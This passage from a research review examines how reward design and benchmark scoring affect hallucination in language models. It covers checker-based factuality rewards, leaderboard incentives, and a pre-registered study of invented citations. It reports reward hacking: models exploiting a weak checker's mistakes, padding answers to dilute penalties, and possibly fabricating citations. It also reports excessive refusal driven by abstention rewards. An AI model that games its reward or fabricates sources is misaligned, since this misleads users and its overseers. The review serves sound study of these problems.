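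| Support, detail and relevance | 31% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 21% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 38% |

Rewarding only full support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less and the model's creative writing got worse. With the checklist alone, the model wrote much more and supported less of it. The combined reward improved the results in every column, but support rose only modestly. The first column is an all-or-nothing test, which longer answers have more chances to fail.

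The combined reward still puts support first. An answer with an unsupported sentence scores at most 0.5, and a fully supported answer scores at least 0.5. Suppose the three-claim answer covers one of five required points and the 20-claim answer covers all five. Before relevance is counted, the short answer scores 0.56 and the long one 0.32. The checklist matters most when answers are equal on support. If every answer in a GRPO group has an unsupported sentence, the support-only reward has no effect, but the checklist still gives the more complete ones higher scores.

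Wang and colleagues used checklists built the same way for training and testing, so part of the rise in the checklist score may reflect the tendencies of the models that wrote the checklists. The creative-writing results are less open to this problem because they come from a separate comparison.

### Facts that the sources leave out

If a biography says that a chemist had two sisters, and no retrieved page discusses her family, VeriScore counts the claim as unsupported even if it is true. This discourages the model from stating little-documented facts. The binary reward does not penalize the claim, even if the model invented it.

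The gap is probably widest for obscure subjects, where models are also most likely to invent things. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training and discarded prompts with fewer than three. Those pages may not cover a new claim the model makes during training. When they tested long answers, however, they counted unsupported claims as errors and still found far fewer errors, so the model does not seem to have relied heavily on inventions that the pages could not contradict.

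### When the checker is wrong

Tian and colleagues asked people to check some of the answers from the older Llama 1 7B. The table shows the share of claims rated correct, before and after factuality training.

| | Biographies: before → after | Medical answers: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Human checkers | 58% → 85% | 66% → 84% |
| FActScore | 67% → 92% | 53% → 81% |

FActScore underestimated the error rate in biographies and overestimated it in medical answers. Training cut the error rate on biographies by 63% according to the human ratings and 76% according to FActScore. On medical answers, the cuts were 52% and 58% respectively. FActScore therefore overstated the improvement, but most of it was real. Meta's experiment has no such human check. Its researchers trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, but any weakness the two versions share would affect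 both the reward and the test.

A model can learn to exploit a checker's consistent mistakes, while random ones mostly add noise to training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two checkers that judged whether answers met lists of medical and scientific criteria. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. During training with the weaker checker, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger checker, the two sets of scores stayed close together. The panel still rejected 15–28% of the criteria that the stronger checker had newly credited, but this share did not grow during training.

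If the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a model can also reduce it by padding the answer. Adding ten safe claims to an answer with two false claims out of ten halves the penalty. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a reward that weights claims so that redundant ones affect it less. The strength of its factuality penalty also depends on how well the answer performs the medical task. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) discourages vagueness by rewarding both relevance to the question and the share of claims that a checker could verify.

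Another approach is to give doubtful verdicts less weight. *FARCA* (2026), which, like Li and Ng's method, scores facts in the model's reasoning, weights each verdict by its estimated reliability. A wrong verdict would still count in full if it was rated fully reliable. Extra filters can also add errors. When *FLAME* used a classifier to skip sentences that needed no checking, such as "Of course", the precision of biographies fell from 45% to 43%, probably because the classifier was inaccurate.

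### The cost of checking

Meta's training run needed about 16,000 checks because it sampled four answers to each of roughly 4,000 prompts. At an estimated $4 per answer, human checking would have cost about $64,000. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so checking them all one at a time would have taken about 22 days. Meta's faster version took less than five seconds per answer, or under a day in total, but it ran on 32 high-end graphics processors in addition to the 40 that trained the model.

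The binary reward takes less computation because the checker reads the whole answer once instead of examining every claim separately. With the web pages collected in advance, the checker processed answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reduces the work done during training by preparing a checklist of facts for each question beforehand. It adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

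## Is the score to blame, or the training method?

The claim that scoring sustains hallucination has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a model learns to guess if its training rewards guessing. The strong version is that hallucination persists mainly because public leaderboards rank models by right-or-wrong scores. The weak version could be true and the strong one false, for example if the reward for guessing comes from human raters who aren't influenced by leaderboards.

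Kalai and colleagues made the strong claim in their 2025 preprint, whose abstract describes the penalty for uncertain answers as a problem that "can only be addressed through a socio-technical mitigation". They mean rescoring the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They are more cautious in the *Nature* article, where they acknowledge that many techniques already reduce hallucination, some of them substantially even in frontier models, but argue that the accompanying loss of accuracy hinders their adoption. In a talk on the theory, Vempala called the group's work "entirely theoretical". The experiment in the *Nature* article tested whether a new scoring rule would favour a remedy, but did not test whether the old scores had caused the problem.

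### Same algorithm, different reward

The weak claim has good experimental support. In the TruthRL experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave less than half as many wrong answers when the reward penalised errors, even though the training algorithm was the same. Shi and colleagues also kept the algorithm unchanged, and restored refusals in most of their models by adding questions for which "I don't know" earned the reward.

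A reward can also encourage guessing on tasks unlike the ones it scored. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper by Srijith Ravikumar, describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests they had no suitable tool for, such as asking for the current time without access to a clock. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems made models more likely to call tools they did not have, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar argues that the reward taught them always to produce a number, and that this habit spread to other tasks. But Yin and colleagues saw a similar rise when they only prompted a model to reason, without further training, so the reward may not be the whole cause.

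The training algorithm matters too. GRPO's scaling can distort the size of a penalty, and rewards for abstaining have made some models stop answering altogether. A developer who corrects the score can therefore still get a model that abstains far too much or too little.

A model can also learn to produce falsehoods without a reward. Base models already produce them, and supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to state facts it never learned. Vempala told IBM Think, IBM's news site, that developers could change the pretraining objective to penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong next word. He warned that this might make models worse overall, because nobody fully understands why the present objective works so well.

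### From a leaderboard to a model

One objection to the strong claim is that leaderboard scores play no part in the RLHF reward, so changing a leaderboard's scoring rule does not change how the reward model scores answers. Kalai and colleagues reply that benchmarks still influence which models and methods developers keep.

Ravikumar distinguishes three places where an incentive can act: the training reward, the choice of which models to release, and decisions about how a product should behave. Changing how benchmarks are scored directly affects which models are released. It affects the training reward only if developers also train on the benchmark, as some do with GSM8K. It has no direct effect on product decisions, so a company can make its medical assistant cautious regardless of how leaderboards score models.

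Selection can sustain hallucination only if developers have candidate models that differ in how often they guess, and tend to choose the ones that guess more. There is little public evidence of such choices. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) assumes that organisations use benchmark rankings to choose models, which concerns customers more than developers. Its main point is that picking the highest score rewards luck as well as ability, especially when many models compete. For example, it counts 173 models tested on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

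Guessing gives a model more chances to score by luck. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing adds 10 right answers on average, but about one time in five it adds 13 or more. A developer that picks the top scorer from many candidates may therefore favour guessing more than its average benefit suggests.

IBM Think reports that Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said on a podcast that benchmarks push providers to maximise accuracy even if hallucinations increase. IBM develops the Granite models, so Hay speaks from inside the industry, but he did not name a specific model or decision.

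OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini seems to go against the claim, because the model's accuracy on SimpleQA was two points below o4-mini's. The newer model may have done better on other benchmarks, so the release could still fit selection by average accuracy. Better evidence would be a developer's records of how it chose between two candidates with similar knowledge but different abstention rates. No such records appear to be public.

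Human feedback is a rival explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists reward models alongside leaderboards as a source of pressure to guess. The pressure from reward models acts directly on the model's parameters, and it would remain even if every leaderboard began penalising errors, unless developers also changed the feedback.

### Progress under right-or-wrong leaderboards

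Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates far less often on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.5 did a few months earlier, even though most of the influential benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. This suggests that developers can reduce hallucination before the leaderboards change, and that leaderboards are not the main obstacle.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through post-training without the changes Ravikumar wants, and he considers this the strongest objection to his case for reform. He replies with a narrower claim, which he calls a conjecture, that post-training helps when a model has low confidence in its answer but not when it is confident in a wrong one. He says he would stop claiming that reform is necessary if a post-training method brought errors below 10% on questions with no possible answer, without any change in scoring.

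His evidence that post-training falls short is limited. He relies partly on the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in only two reasoning models. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% is well below 10%, but it does not meet his condition, because the questions in AA-Omniscience do have answers.

Some rankings did change, which is a better defence of the strong claim. Artificial Analysis introduced its net score in November 2025, and the best results rose sharply within a year. If developers were aiming for a higher net score, public scores do influence how models behave.

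However, this defence weakens Kalai and colleagues' prediction that a single hallucination test will have little effect, because if it is right, one test had a large effect. The timing also cannot show whether developers were responding to the score, customer complaints or something else.

### A pre-registered study of invented citations

An answer with invented sources looks as well supported as one with real sources until somebody checks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) investigates whether models invent citations because they lack knowledge or because training encourages it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model, so the results could not influence them.

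The test has 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 about real but rarely cited works, and 100 about works that do not exist. A model is unlikely to know the right citation for an obscure work and cannot know one for a nonexistent work. Naboulsi reasoned that if missing knowledge were the only cause, models should behave similarly on both of these groups of questions.

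The main experiment used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each came in four versions: the base model, a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning, a copy saved after DPO, and the final release. Tülu 3's last stage of training used a correctness reward. All 12 versions answered every question with four prompts:

1. The question alone.
2. The question with a request for at least two academic citations.
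3. The question with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation.
4. The question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, but no mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search checked those that the databases had not confirmed. After a sample showed that some citations had been wrongly confirmed, the model checked many of the confirmed ones too. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, so answers with no citations did not count.

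| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training increases fabrication most for obscure works | No: it rose about as steeply for well-known works |
| Asking for citations increases fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | Yes |
| A classifier can detect invented citations from the internal activity of Tülu 3 70B | Untested at that size, but it worked for the 8B version |
| A judge that sees only surface features of citations prefers post-trained answers | Yes, mainly because they contain more citations |

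For obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. This rise was expected to be larger than the rise for well-known works, but no such difference appeared. The experiment used 12 of the 23 planned model versions, which gave it only a 73% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. After seeing this result, Naboulsi added three more of the planned versions under a rule fixed before collecting their answers. That raised the chance to 83%, but the difference still did not appear.

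Fabrication rose broadly, but this counts only weakly against an incentive to invent citations. A rater who never checks sources would reward a fake citation for a famous work as readily as one for an obscure work, so we would expect such an incentive to cause a broad rise.

The results by training stage are more informative about whether the score or the training method is to blame. Each cell shows the percentage of answers with any citation, then the percentage with an invented one, across all questions and prompts.

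| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21 / 9 | 62 / 36 | 80 / 51 | 80 / 53 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19 / 9 | 67 / 29 | 84 / 41 | 84 / 41 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 / 3 | 55 / 34 | 76 / 49 | 76 / 49 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, accounted for 60–70% of the rise in fake citations in each model. DPO accounted for most of the rest. The final stage, which used a correctness reward, added almost nothing to the rise but did not reverse any of it.

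Much of the rise occurred because the finished models cited sources more often than the base models did. Among answers that contained a citation, the share with an invented one stayed at about 48% in Tülu 3 70B and 64% in OLMo 2, the two larger models, but rose from 44% to 66% in Tülu 3 8B.

When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models rose from 34% to 74%. In base models it fell from 9% to 1%, because they mostly stopped citing. Asking for a longer answer raised the post-trained rate only to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Adding three models barely changed the post-trained result. But one of them, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model. Its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

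Across the 12 original versions, telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced fabrication from 29% to 8% for obscure works and from 55% to 14% for nonexistent ones. The models knew no more than before, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain the fake citations. But the share of answers with any citation also halved, and some of the lost citations were probably real.

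Given one real citation and one invented one, the internal classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time in Tülu 3 8B, on questions outside its training data. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. This fits earlier evidence that models contain information about their errors that they do not use when they answer.

The surface-feature judge preferred post-trained OLMo 2 answers to base answers in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricated more, but Naboulsi has no evidence that the developers used such a reward.

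The study never changed a training reward, which is its biggest limitation. Instruction-following alone could produce the same results, since a model told to cite sources will invent some if it can't recall any. Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven". A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts, rewarding some copies for citing sources that exist and others only for the number of sources they cite.

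The measurements also have errors. On a sample chosen to include many fabrications, about 22% of the citations that the checking process labeled invented were real, and the process missed about the same share of the invented ones. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels. Partway through, the language model used for checking became more likely to label a citation invented, but a test found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the large differences between prompts and stages.

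### Would users accept more refusals?

Even if better scoring would reduce hallucination, developers might have commercial reasons to resist it. Wei Xing argued in The Conversation in 2025 that users would leave a chatbot that often declined to answer. Xing also objected that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service with many users. According to IBM Think, Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, similarly said that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful.

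Developers already offer models that decline to answer many hard questions. In tests for *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Those rates overstate how often an ordinary user would see a refusal, because people also ask about well-documented subjects, on which recent models make few errors. The rates also don't measure how users react to refusals.

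A model that abstains more also does not necessarily give fewer right answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of the same benchmark's questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%. The researchers still share Xing's concern about excessive refusal, and they recommend that a model tell users where to find reliable information when it declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues reply that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model that has no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to work out how confident it is. This is an unusually easy case, but the amount of computation also depends on the method. Checking answers for consistency adds model calls to every question, while a model trained to abstain needs only one call. Xing's objection therefore applies mainly to checks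 made each time a model answers.

If Xing is right about users, developers would still feel some pressure from customers to build models that guess even after the leaderboards changed, which is a further problem for the strong claim. Open rubrics might ease the conflict by letting one model guess freely for a user who wants ideas and abstain for one who needs reliable facts, but current models do not follow stated penalties well enough.

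### Benchmarks and developers that count errors

Only some evaluations penalise errors so far. AA-Omniscience does, while other projects publish abstention figures without penalising errors. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, the FACTS leaderboard reports both accuracy and how often models hedge, while MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still give no credit for declining. OpenAI has published how often some models were right, were wrong and abstained on SimpleQA, and Anthropic has reported how abstention and errors changed between versions of Mythos.

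Some scoring rules have the opposite flaw and reward refusing to answer. *SSP-Bench* (2026) counts a refusal as a non-hallucinated response. A model that refused every question would get a perfect hallucination score, so readers need the benchmark's separate abstention figures to interpret that score.

Penalizing wrong answers can greatly change how models rank. Ravikumar rescored the 2024 SimpleQA results of eight models with penalties of 1 and 2 points for each wrong answer. The table shows four of these models, with ranks in brackets, and a program that always abstains.

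| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 (1st) | 48.1 | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 (2nd) | 60.8 | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 (3rd) | 36.1 | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 (7th) | 19.3 | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the models, although it attempted only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. The program that always abstains beats every model at both penalties. A ranking with one fixed penalty can therefore be as misleading as one by accuracy, particularly on a very hard test. Ravikumar recommends publishing abstention rates and results for a range of penalties, so that readers can use the penalty that suits their purpose.

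He suggests first reporting the new scores beside the old ones to keep results comparable with earlier years. Testers would also need cleaner answer keys. He cites an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly scores one point too low under binary grading, but four points too low if wrong answers carry a penalty of 3. He also wants abstention rates broken down by language and subject, because a good overall score could hide that a model declines to answer far more often for speakers of languages with little training data.
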